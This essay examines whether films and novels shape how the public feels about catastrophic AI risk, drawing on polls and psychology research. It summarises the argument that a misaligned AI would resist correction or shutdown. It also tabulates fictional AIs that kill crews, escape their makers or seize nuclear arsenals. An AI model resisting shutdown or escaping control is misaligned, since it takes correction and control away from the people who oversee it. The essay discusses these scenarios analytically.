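# Fiction, Public Intuitions about AI Risk, and Whether Stories Make the Danger Feel Real

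## What is being asked, and which stories are meant

Fiction has portrayed artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to humanity for about a century. In recent years, AI researchers and company heads have begun to warn that the danger is real, and surveys find that much of the public accepts the warning. Yet daily life goes on much as before, and someone who sincerely accepts that AI might end human civilisation can still sleep well and ask a chatbot to draft an email. Many people first met the idea of a dangerous machine in a film or novel. The questions here are whether such stories help explain this calm and whether they could disturb it without misleading anyone.

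### Accepting a danger and feeling it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part or all of humanity. The term does not cover other harms, such as lost jobs, faked videos and biased software. Intellectual assent means accepting a claim as true or probable when asked to judge it. Felt concern is worry experienced as emotion, and it tends to affect what a person notices and does. For example, a smoker gives intellectual assent when agreeing that cigarettes cause cancer, and feels concern while waiting for the result of a biopsy.

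The argument for taking the risk seriously is roughly as follows. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check what aims the training has produced. A system far more capable than people, with aims slightly different from those its makers intended, would have a reason to resist being corrected or shut down, because either could keep it from achieving its aims. The argument does not require the system to be malicious or conscious.

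Some of the people who build these systems find the argument strong. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, collects what several of them said in September 2026. Evan Hubinger leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match the intended ones. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberately slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Others disagree, including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. Though a sceptic, she too used a film to name the risk.

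### Three questions that need different evidence

Discussions of AI films tend to conflate three questions. One is whether fiction supplies the pictures that come to mind when people hear "AI". There are signs that it does. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, recalls that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". This is good evidence of what picture editors associated with AI, but weaker evidence about readers, who did not choose the pictures.

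Whether stories change what people believe or feel is a separate question. Someone may picture a red-eyed robot at every mention of AI and still think the danger negligible. To show an effect, a researcher has to compare people who met a story with similar people who did not, or the same people before and after. Without such a comparison, the influence may well run the other way. The billing for *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a discussion of killer-AI films on American public radio, said that these works now "feel more real than ever", but it was the news that had changed since their release.

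Another question is whether any change in people's views makes them more accurate. A change in how worried people are does not by itself show that they have become better informed or more complacent. Nobody knows the real probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers cannot check whether a film moved its audience's estimates closer to it. They can check whether viewers come away with a better understanding of how such a catastrophe could happen and what would count as a warning sign. A film could mislead viewers badly about these things even if it gave them roughly the right idea of how large the danger is.

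### The stories

A fairly small set of works comes up repeatedly in these debates. The last two in the list below are recent studio films.

| Work | What the machine does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (play by Karel Čapek, 1920) | Artificial workers, the first "robots", revolt and kill all of humanity but one man | Their makers sell them as cheap labour; a scientist makes some of them more human, and they come to despise their masters |
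| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer, kills most of the crew | The astronauts plan to disconnect it; Arthur C. Clarke's novel adds that orders to hide the mission's purpose had unbalanced it |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | An American defence computer joins its Soviet counterpart and rules the world by nuclear threat | Its makers built it to prevent war, and it concludes that people cannot keep the peace themselves |
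| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer nearly launches a nuclear war | It cannot tell a game from reality and is trying to win; it stops when it works out that nobody can |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, a defence network, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors | It becomes self-aware and treats all people as a threat |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines keep people unconscious in a simulated world | They use human bodies as a source of power after a war in which people blotted out the sun |
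| *Her* (2013) | An operating system and its owner fall in love; it then leaves, along with all the others | It outgrows human company and bears no ill will |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava, an android, charms a programmer into helping it escape, and leaves him locked in | It wants to get out before its maker replaces it |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The Entity, an AI loose on the world's networks, takes over one nuclear arsenal after another | It means to wipe out humanity and outlast the war in a protected vault; the film offers little further motive |
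| *Tron: Ares* (2025) | A program built as a soldier crosses into the physical world and disobeys its maker | It wants a lasting life of its own |

The machines in these stories have more varied motives than the genre's reputation suggests. The robots of *R.U.R.* act out of resentment, and HAL and Skynet act largely out of fear of being switched off. Colossus and the computer in *WarGames* hate nobody, and are dangerous because they pursue the task their makers set. *Her* has no catastrophe.

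*The Terminator* is by far the best remembered of these films. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a viewing guide by two Associated Press film writers, calls it "perhaps the preeminent cinematic vision" of a world on its way to AI rule. The guide also quotes its director, James Cameron: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." Other films in the guide bring the plot to younger audiences. In the family film *WALL-E* (2008), a HAL-like autopilot is in charge of what is left of humanity, and in a 2021 animated comedy, a phone assistant begins to take over the world.

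Cameron's remark blurs a useful distinction between entertainment fiction and scenarios. Entertainment fiction means films, series, games and novels that people make mainly for others to enjoy, and a director's comments forty years later don't change that. A scenario is a detailed story of a possible future, with dates, whose writers want readers to judge it as a forecast or a warning. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best known. Both kinds invent their events, but factual errors matter more in a scenario. A human body would make a very poor battery, but this is no great objection to *The Matrix*, since the plot needs only a villain and a prison. A mistake of that size in a scenario would be a reason to stop trusting it.

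### How many people worry, and how much

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults are very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% are not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the threat closer to Skynet. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

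Answers to such questions can depend on how people interpret them. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned, if at all, they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% answered "very" or "somewhat". Respondents could take the question to mean either how worried they were, given how likely they thought extinction was, or how bad extinction would be. On the second reading, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can honestly answer "very concerned". On either reading, the answer doesn't show whether the person ever thinks about extinction outside a survey.

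In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rises from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changes, from 45% to 44%. Both groups have had the same *Terminator* films to watch for four decades, so news and party politics seem a much likelier cause of a split that opened within three years than cinema does, although the figures cannot prove this.

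Other pollsters ask about likelihood, which comes closer to testing assent alone. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, days after the warnings from inside the AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 17% figure is strange, because if one adult in six held that view the way people hold beliefs about their own mortgage, it would be hard to miss. Many of them were probably expressing a mood, or agreeing that it might happen someday.

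Likelihood and worry can also differ within one poll. In an earlier YouGov survey, nine possible causes of human extinction ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. AI came near the bottom on likelihood, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This makes it hard to argue that everyday contact with chatbots soothes people, though frequent users may differ in other ways, such as age or how closely they follow the news.

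The gap shows most clearly in a poll that asked the same people both kinds of question. For *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. In all, 25% of the voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which is roughly nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

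"Don't care" is too strong a gloss on this. A list of two is short, and a voter may dread AI and still put the rent and a war ahead of it, or may doubt that any politician can do much about it. With more room on the list AI does better. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results of an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8–12 October, in which respondents could mark many issues as among the most important to their vote:

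| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Even the 35% overstates worry about catastrophe, since "artificial intelligence" on a list of election issues also covers jobs, electricity bills and local data centres. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports much the same top issues in Gallup's pre-election survey: the economy, health care and the Iran war. In January, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year.

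How people act is a stricter test of whether they feel the danger than how they answer a questionnaire, but there is little evidence of this kind. SmarterArticles points to a march in London on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety. About 300 people came. Few people march about anything, so the turnout cannot show that everyone else feels nothing. Still, it is what we would expect if many people agreed that AI is dangerous but few felt concerned. The essay also stresses that AI was not among the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, but this is a poor argument because respondents could only rate the worries on Gallup's list.

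Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, has a simple explanation for the gap: as long as voters do not see AI's effects in their own lives, the danger stays theoretical. If Jain is right, a good deal turns on whether a story can stand in for the missing experience. Three positions compete on this:

- Fiction misleads people: it teaches them to look for armed robots with a grudge, so that they either fear the wrong thing or dismiss the real danger as a film plot.
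- People need stories, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe and an argument alone seldom makes an unfamiliar danger feel real.
- Audiences know fiction from fact, so they enjoy the film, leave its dangers in the cinema and form their views of AI from news, experts and their own use of it.

These positions can overlap. Javorsky, who has spent years trying to get the Terminator out of press coverage, also told Scientific American that "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine". Her institute sponsors competitions for writers to come up with something better.

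## How imagining an event changes the sense of risk

Javorsky assumes that people must picture a danger before they will act on it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested the more modest idea that picturing an event changes how likely it seems. Their studies mostly concerned elections, illnesses and consumer products, and the participants were often American students, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. Some of the best-known effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the studies.

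### Judging by what comes to mind

People rarely have statistics to hand when they wonder how common or likely something is. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge instead by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

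In one experiment, fame made some names easier to recall than others. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some then wrote down all the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

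The letter experiment in the same paper is better known but weaker. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 participants about five consonants, including K and R, that are all more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Of the participants, 105 thought most of the five were more common as the first letter. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people can easily search their memory for words by first letter but find it hard to search by third. A chapter in the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* points out that readers can imagine doing this search themselves. But by the word count Tversky and Kahneman relied on, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter, and they chose all five from those eight. Anyone who had noticed that most consonants are more common as the first letter than as the third would have got all five wrong without searching their memory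 for words. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998, availability predicted the answers poorly.

Neither experiment deals with an event that has never happened. For such events, Tversky and Kahneman only conjectured that people try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. The event seems impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if several do or if a single one is compelling. Their example was a film-goer who sees an accident start a nuclear war on screen and for a while thinks such a war more likely. They had no data on this and expected readers to recognise it. They also cited a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that the people managing flood risk were "very much prisoners of their experience" and prepared for nothing worse than the worst recent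 flood.

The number of instances people recall and the ease of recalling them can have opposite effects on their judgments. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) describe the classic demonstration, in which participants wrote down either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, although they had produced more evidence of assertiveness. Finding the last few was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were not assertive. Schwarz (2023) reports that people who recall many of their own risky habits likewise infer that they are at lower risk than people who recall only a few.

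Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled 582 results from experiments of this type and found a medium-sized effect on average. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, and estimated that it could account for up to a third of the effect. In experiments that repeated the standard version, the feeling of ease accounted for between a third and a half of the effect. So the effect is probably real, but smaller and less well understood than textbooks suggest.

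### Imagining an event, and failing to

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain how an imaginary event came about, and thought that working out the causes changed people's minds. Carroll asked some students to explain the result as well as imagine it, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team, and the results were less clear. Those who imagined a good season were more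 likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the win–loss record they expected.

Imagining an event can also affect what people do. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that about 47% of householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only been told about its advantages.

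All these events are easy to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a paper first published in 1985, asked what happens when the event is hard to picture. They told students that "Hyposcenia-B", an illness they had invented, was spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and frequent severe headaches, which most people have had at some time. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, which is harder to picture because few people know what it feels like.

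Some of the students only read the description and then rated how likely they were to catch the illness. Others first imagined having it over three weeks and wrote down in detail how they thought they would feel. The type of symptom made no reliable difference to the ratings of students who only read, but it made a large difference among those who imagined the illness. Students who imagined the headaches and muscle aches thought they were more likely to fall ill. Students who tried to imagine the inflamed liver thought they were less likely to fall ill than students who had only read about the same symptoms.

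The availability heuristic explains why imagining an event can make it seem either more or less likely. If people take ease of imagining as a sign that an event is likely, they take difficulty as a sign that it is unlikely, and they notice the difficulty only when they try. Losing control of an AI system far more capable than people is more like the inflamed liver than the headache, because someone can accept each step of the argument and still have nothing to picture. If Sherman and colleagues' result carries over, asking people to imagine such an event could make it seem less likely than a plain statement would, unless they were also given something to picture. The students were judging their own risk of a familiar kind of illness, though, and people may respond differently to an event that would happen to everyone at once.

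Other studies also support the reversal. A later study with the same invented illness again found that imagining its symptoms altered students' sense of vulnerability. *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals* (Petrova and Cialdini, 2005) reports three studies of advertisements that invite people to imagine owning a product. When the advertisement was not vivid, or the participants had poor visual imagination, the invitation made people like the product less. *Imagination and Message Framing*, a study of health messages, cites three experiments by Philip Broemer in which warnings about the harms of unhealthy behaviour worked better when people could easily imagine the symptoms. It also notes that other researchers have found otherwise.

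A warning about AI might also do less damage if the writer told readers that everybody finds the event hard to picture. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked people to recall twelve events from their childhood, a hard task that normally leaves people thinking that their memory of childhood is poor. Participants who were told that most people find the task difficult did not draw that conclusion.

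During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested how imagining a real danger affects people's sense of risk. Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Risks, real and imagined*, discuss a study of 546 Americans, some of whom imagined a personal story of infection, such as a guest who starts coughing over dinner and tests positive three days later. Older adults who did this rated the risk of transmission higher and looked for more information about it. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes related work by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, in which participants imagined a COVID-related event, guessed how common the virus was in their area, and then saw the correct figure. Their sense of risk moved towards that figure, and the change was still there one to three weeks later. The correction worked better when people had imagined the scenario. This is about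 the best evidence that imagination can make people's sense of risk more accurate as well as more intense. But the exercise depended on showing people a correct figure, and there is no such figure for the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Borrowed memories

Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) propose in *Imagining the Future* that when people think about a new danger, they recall similar experiences and use them to simulate it. In their model, the easier the danger is to simulate, the more likely it seems. Experiences also compete for attention, so a memory that only slightly resembles the danger can crowd out one that would have been more useful for simulating it, making the danger seem less likely.

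The idea came from some odd results in three American surveys in 2020, with 4,525 participants. On average, people thought that 8.6% of those who caught COVID would die, and the median estimate was 3.3%. Scientists at the time put the figure at about 0.68%. People who had been in hospital within the past year for something other than COVID gave an average of 11.8%, against 7.9% for everyone else. People who overestimated how many Americans have red hair also gave higher estimates for COVID deaths. The strangest result was that people aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of dying, if infected, at 8%, when it was about 0.01%, while the oldest group put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people had lived through many other troubles, and that those memories interfered with imagining this one.

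Survey results like these could have other explanations, so the economists also ran an experiment in which people estimated the risk of a severe cyberattack. They prompted some participants to think about particular past experiences first. As the model predicts, prompts about experiences more similar to a cyberattack raised estimates more, even when those experiences had nothing to do with computers, and the prompts weakened the influence of other experiences.

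Bordalo and colleagues name the arrival of AI among the new shocks people have to judge in this way. But their data concern events people lived through, not events they saw in films. If a remembered film works like a remembered experience, it could either make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine or keep people from making a better comparison.

### Detail makes a story more believable and less probable

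A story that people can picture needs details, and details come at a price. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Neither factor can be greater than 1, so the combination can never be more probable than A or B alone. People who judge it more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

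In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people can easily judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Their best-known example describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

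The version given to forecasters matters more here because it concerns the future and its participants were experts. In July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 professional analysts estimated the probability of various events in the following year. Some judged "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the United States and the Soviet Union, while others judged a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion, which also had to happen, made the forecast seem more than three times as likely.

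In 1982 Poland was under martial law, and an invasion was easy to imagine. An invasion would also explain a suspension of relations that would otherwise be puzzling. The analysts seem to have judged how coherent the story was and reported that judgment as a probability.

Critics have objected that the Linda problem is partly a matter of wording. Someone who sees both options side by side may reasonably take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". This objection cannot explain the Istanbul result, since no analyst saw both versions. A stronger objection is that people reason better about counts than about probabilities, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves found. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many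 of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did.

Readers may be right to revise their estimates after a detailed story. An analyst who had never considered Poland learns of one way the breakdown could happen, and may sensibly raise the estimate for a breakdown by any route. The mistake is to judge the particular story more probable than the outcome it leads to. A reader who finishes a vivid account of an AI disaster may be right to think disaster somewhat more likely than before, but should still think that this particular disaster will almost certainly not happen.

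*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) found in thirteen experiments that learning the causes of a risk, and how improbable each one is, can make the risk seem smaller. Presumably people attend to the small numbers and fail to add them up. A novelist gives no such numbers, so a novel should mostly avoid this effect, but a careful forecaster who attaches a probability to each cause may make the risk seem smaller.

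### Absorption in a story

The experiments described so far used a few sentences of text and required some mental effort. A film or novel supplies most of what its audience imagines, and people often lose track of time while they follow it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "transportation", and in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) they tested whether it changes beliefs.

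Readers rated fifteen statements on a seven-point scale to show how absorbed, or "transported", they were in a story. The statements covered attention (whether the reader's mind wandered), emotion (whether the story affected them) and imagery (whether they could picture the scenes and characters). The main story, "Murder at the Mall", is about a college student whose little sister is stabbed to death in a shopping centre by a psychiatric patient. In an experiment with 97 readers, those who were more absorbed agreed more strongly with views the story implies, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In another, 69 readers marked any passage that seemed false to them, and the more absorbed readers marked fewer. This fits an important claim of the theory of transportation, that absorbed readers argue less with what they read.

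Green and Brock presented the same story to some readers as fact and to others as fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed readers became or to what they believed afterwards. This is evidence against the view that audiences dismiss a film's dangers once it ends, but doesn't refute it. The story was about a stabbing in a shopping centre, which could really happen, so readers could reasonably learn something about the world from it whatever its label. Viewers can tell without a label that Skynet is invented, so the finding may not apply to films about it.

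A larger problem is that most of these results are correlations. Green and Brock did not control who became absorbed, and readers who already distrusted psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. In their last experiment, with 258 readers, they tried to address this by giving some readers instructions that distracted them from the plot. Those readers were less absorbed and agreed less with the story's implied views. This supports the claim that absorption changes readers' beliefs, although the distraction may also have made them miss part of the content.

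### Feeling a risk

Judging that an event is likely is closer to agreeing with a claim than to feeling worried, and people can do one without the other. In 2001 the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues brought together evidence for this in what they called the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. They argued that fear depends partly on things other than how likely and how bad people think an outcome is, such as how vivid it is and how soon it will come. The usual view had been that fear follows from those estimates of likelihood and harm. They also argued that when fear and judgment conflict, fear often determines what people do, as when someone who knows that flying is safer than driving still takes the car.

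Fear also seems to respond weakly to probability. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. Their median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Other participants answered the same question about a painful electric shock, and their median rose only from $7 to $10. If fear responded this weakly to probability in general, a story that made an AI catastrophe frightening could produce much the same fear whether the real probability was one in two or one in ten thousand.

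In another experiment in the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that most people preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 in cash when the chance of getting either was 1%, but preferred the cash when both were certain. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments on thousands of people, did not find the effect. The broader claim that feelings and judgments of risk can diverge rests on much more evidence than this one paper, but the idea that fear barely responds to probability should be treated with caution.

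The psychologist Paul Slovic has worked on the same division for decades. *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, a review for cancer specialists, separates "risk as feelings", which is fast and intuitive, from "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and scientific deliberation. Slovic made a similar case to lawyers in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*. The central idea is the affect heuristic, in which people judge the risks of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it. People who like a technology tend to judge that it has large benefits and small risks, although in reality benefits and risks often increase together. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues showed in 2000 that telling people about a technology's benefits was enough to lower their estimate of its risks.

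If this account is right, people who find chatbots pleasant and useful would play down the danger of AI, but in YouGov's survey frequent users were more worried than other respondents.

Images can change judgments even when the numbers stay the same. In 2000 Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When they wrote that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% of the clinicians refused. When they wrote that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused. The second wording made clinicians picture actual patients attacking someone.

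Fear of one danger can also spread to others. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that reading a newspaper-style account of a single death raised people's estimates of many risks, including risks unrelated to the cause of death. *Public sneezes, private fears*, from the University of Michigan, describes a similar field study from May 2009, during the swine flu outbreak. A member of the research team walked past students on campus, sneezing and coughing near some of them but not others, and a colleague then gave them a short questionnaire. Those who had encountered the sneezer gave higher estimates of an average American's risk of catching a serious disease, having a heart attack before 50, or dying through crime or an accident. The groups had only 26 and 24 students, so the result is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Johnson and Tversky's. A frightening film about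 AI might therefore leave people more anxious in general, even if they learn nothing about AI from it.

### Believing without flinching

The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word "alief" for an automatic mental state that can conflict with what a person believes. *Alief and Belief* (2008) gives the example of visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet many of them tremble. Their alief combines an impression (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an impulse (get off). What they see and hear triggers this state, and evidence about the strength of the glass does little to stop it.

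Most of Gendler's examples involve alief without the matching belief. The opinion polls show the reverse pattern. Some voters in The Argument's survey expected extinction but did not count AI among their top issues. They may have lacked the alief that normally accompanies a belief in mortal danger, since a chat window neither looks nor sounds like a threat. A film can temporarily produce the missing reaction. But if aliefs depend on appearances, viewers may react to metal skeletons and red eyes and still feel no alarm at a chat window.

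Alief is a philosopher's account of familiar behaviour, not an experimental finding, and other philosophers have doubted that it names anything new. Eric Mandelbaum argued in *Against Alief* (2013) that aliefs can explain behaviour only if their content is so much like that of beliefs that they might as well be beliefs. Even if he is right, people do tremble on the glass, and whatever explains that might also help explain why people who accept a danger stay calm.

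### Near and far

Another explanation for the calm is that AI catastrophe feels far away. Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman theorized that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. In one of their studies, students who imagined reading a science fiction book in the distant future tended to describe it as "broadening my horizons", while those who imagined reading it tomorrow tended to describe it as "flipping pages". "Humanity loses control of its future" is an abstract description, the kind people use for distant events. A story about one family on one morning makes the same event feel nearer, which could be how fiction leads people who already accept the risk to worry about it.

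The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments in 2015 and found that distance affected abstract thinking by a little under half a standard deviation (SD). An effect of 0.2 SD usually counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed this literature in 2022, corrected for publication bias, and concluded that both the size of the effects and the evidence for them had been substantially overestimated.

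Making an event feel close also does not necessarily change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write stories about their own lives under possible futures, and notes that earlier attempts to make events feel closer had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

### How large the effects are, and how long they last

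Kurt Braddock and James Dillard published the standard meta-analysis of narrative persuasion in 2016. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Theirs compared people who had received a story with a persuasive point and people who had not. They reported correlations, which convert to SDs as follows:

| What the story was meant to change | Results pooled | People | Correlation | Approximate effect in SDs |
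|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

An effect of 0.35 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. That is respectable for a single short story or film clip, but far from a complete change of mind. The figure for behaviour looks the most impressive, but it rests on only five results and so deserves the least trust. Fictional stories had about as much effect as true ones, which agrees with what Green and Brock found when they changed a story's label. However, most of the pooled studies dealt with everyday matters such as health, and researchers designed or chose the stories to persuade, which is seldom a Hollywood studio's main aim.

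Comparing the effect of a story with that of no message at all shows little about whether stories persuade better than plain arguments. Simon Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics in a smaller meta-analysis in 2015. Statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on what people intended to do, which fits the difference between assent and concern fairly well. Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that which works better depends on how emotionally involved people are. Statistics persuaded better when little was at stake, and anecdotes did when the threat was severe or concerned people's own health or lives. Many people would instead expect higher stakes to make people look harder at the evidence. Extinction from AI is as severe as threats get, but most people do not seem to feel involved, so it is not obvious whether statistics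 or anecdotes would persuade them better.

Much less research covers how long the effects last, because most experimenters hand out the questionnaire right after the story. In 2020, Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker pooled the few studies that included a later follow-up and found that stories still had an advantage over other messages at that point.

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), by Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, reports an experiment in which participants estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product, such as a restaurant or a video game, was positive. Depending on the product, they first saw either a statistic about how many reviews were positive or one reviewer's account of an experience. They gave one estimate immediately and another a day later. Over that day, the effect of the statistics on their estimates shrank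 by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories.

These percentages should not be applied to films about AI, because they cover only one day and concern restaurant reviews, where no lives are at stake. The explanation that Graeber and colleagues tested may carry over better. Participants recalled a story more reliably when its content resembled the later prompt, and less reliably when they also remembered irrelevant material that resembled the prompt. People who read a careful account of how an AI system might escape control have usually already seen several films about killer robots, and they may well think of those robots instead when AI next comes up in conversation.

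## The case that fiction misleads people about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, was among the first to argue at length that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he reports that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They don't claim that these stories are true, but he argues that they are still generalising from fictional evidence, which means reasoning from events in a story as if they were observed cases. *Generalization from fictional evidence*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003.

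### One path through the future

Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing forecasters, who succeed if they turn out to be right, from novelists, who succeed if people keep reading. Even a science fiction writer who is careful about the science puts the story first when the two conflict.

A forecaster can also express uncertainty, for example by giving rain a 30% chance, but a novelist has to decide whether it rains. To show what would happen otherwise, Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Novelists have to settle hundreds of details like this, including ones they know nothing about, and readers then refer to them all by a short name such as "the *Matrix* scenario". The name makes them sound like a single event, which makes readers more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy.

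He then considers how a possibility comes to deserve attention in the first place. An observation provides one bit of evidence for a claim if it is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so each bit doubles the odds on the claim. A story with ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the AI has a body and whether it keeps people alive, is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible stories. If both answers are equally likely each time and none depends on the others, the odds on any one story start at 1 to 1,023. A story with a hundred such details needs 90 bits of evidence just to reach those odds.

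| Bits of evidence, ten-detail story | Bits of evidence, hundred-detail story | Odds on the story | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 98 | about 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 100 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 13 | 103 | about 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 17 | 107 | about 128 to 1 | 99% |

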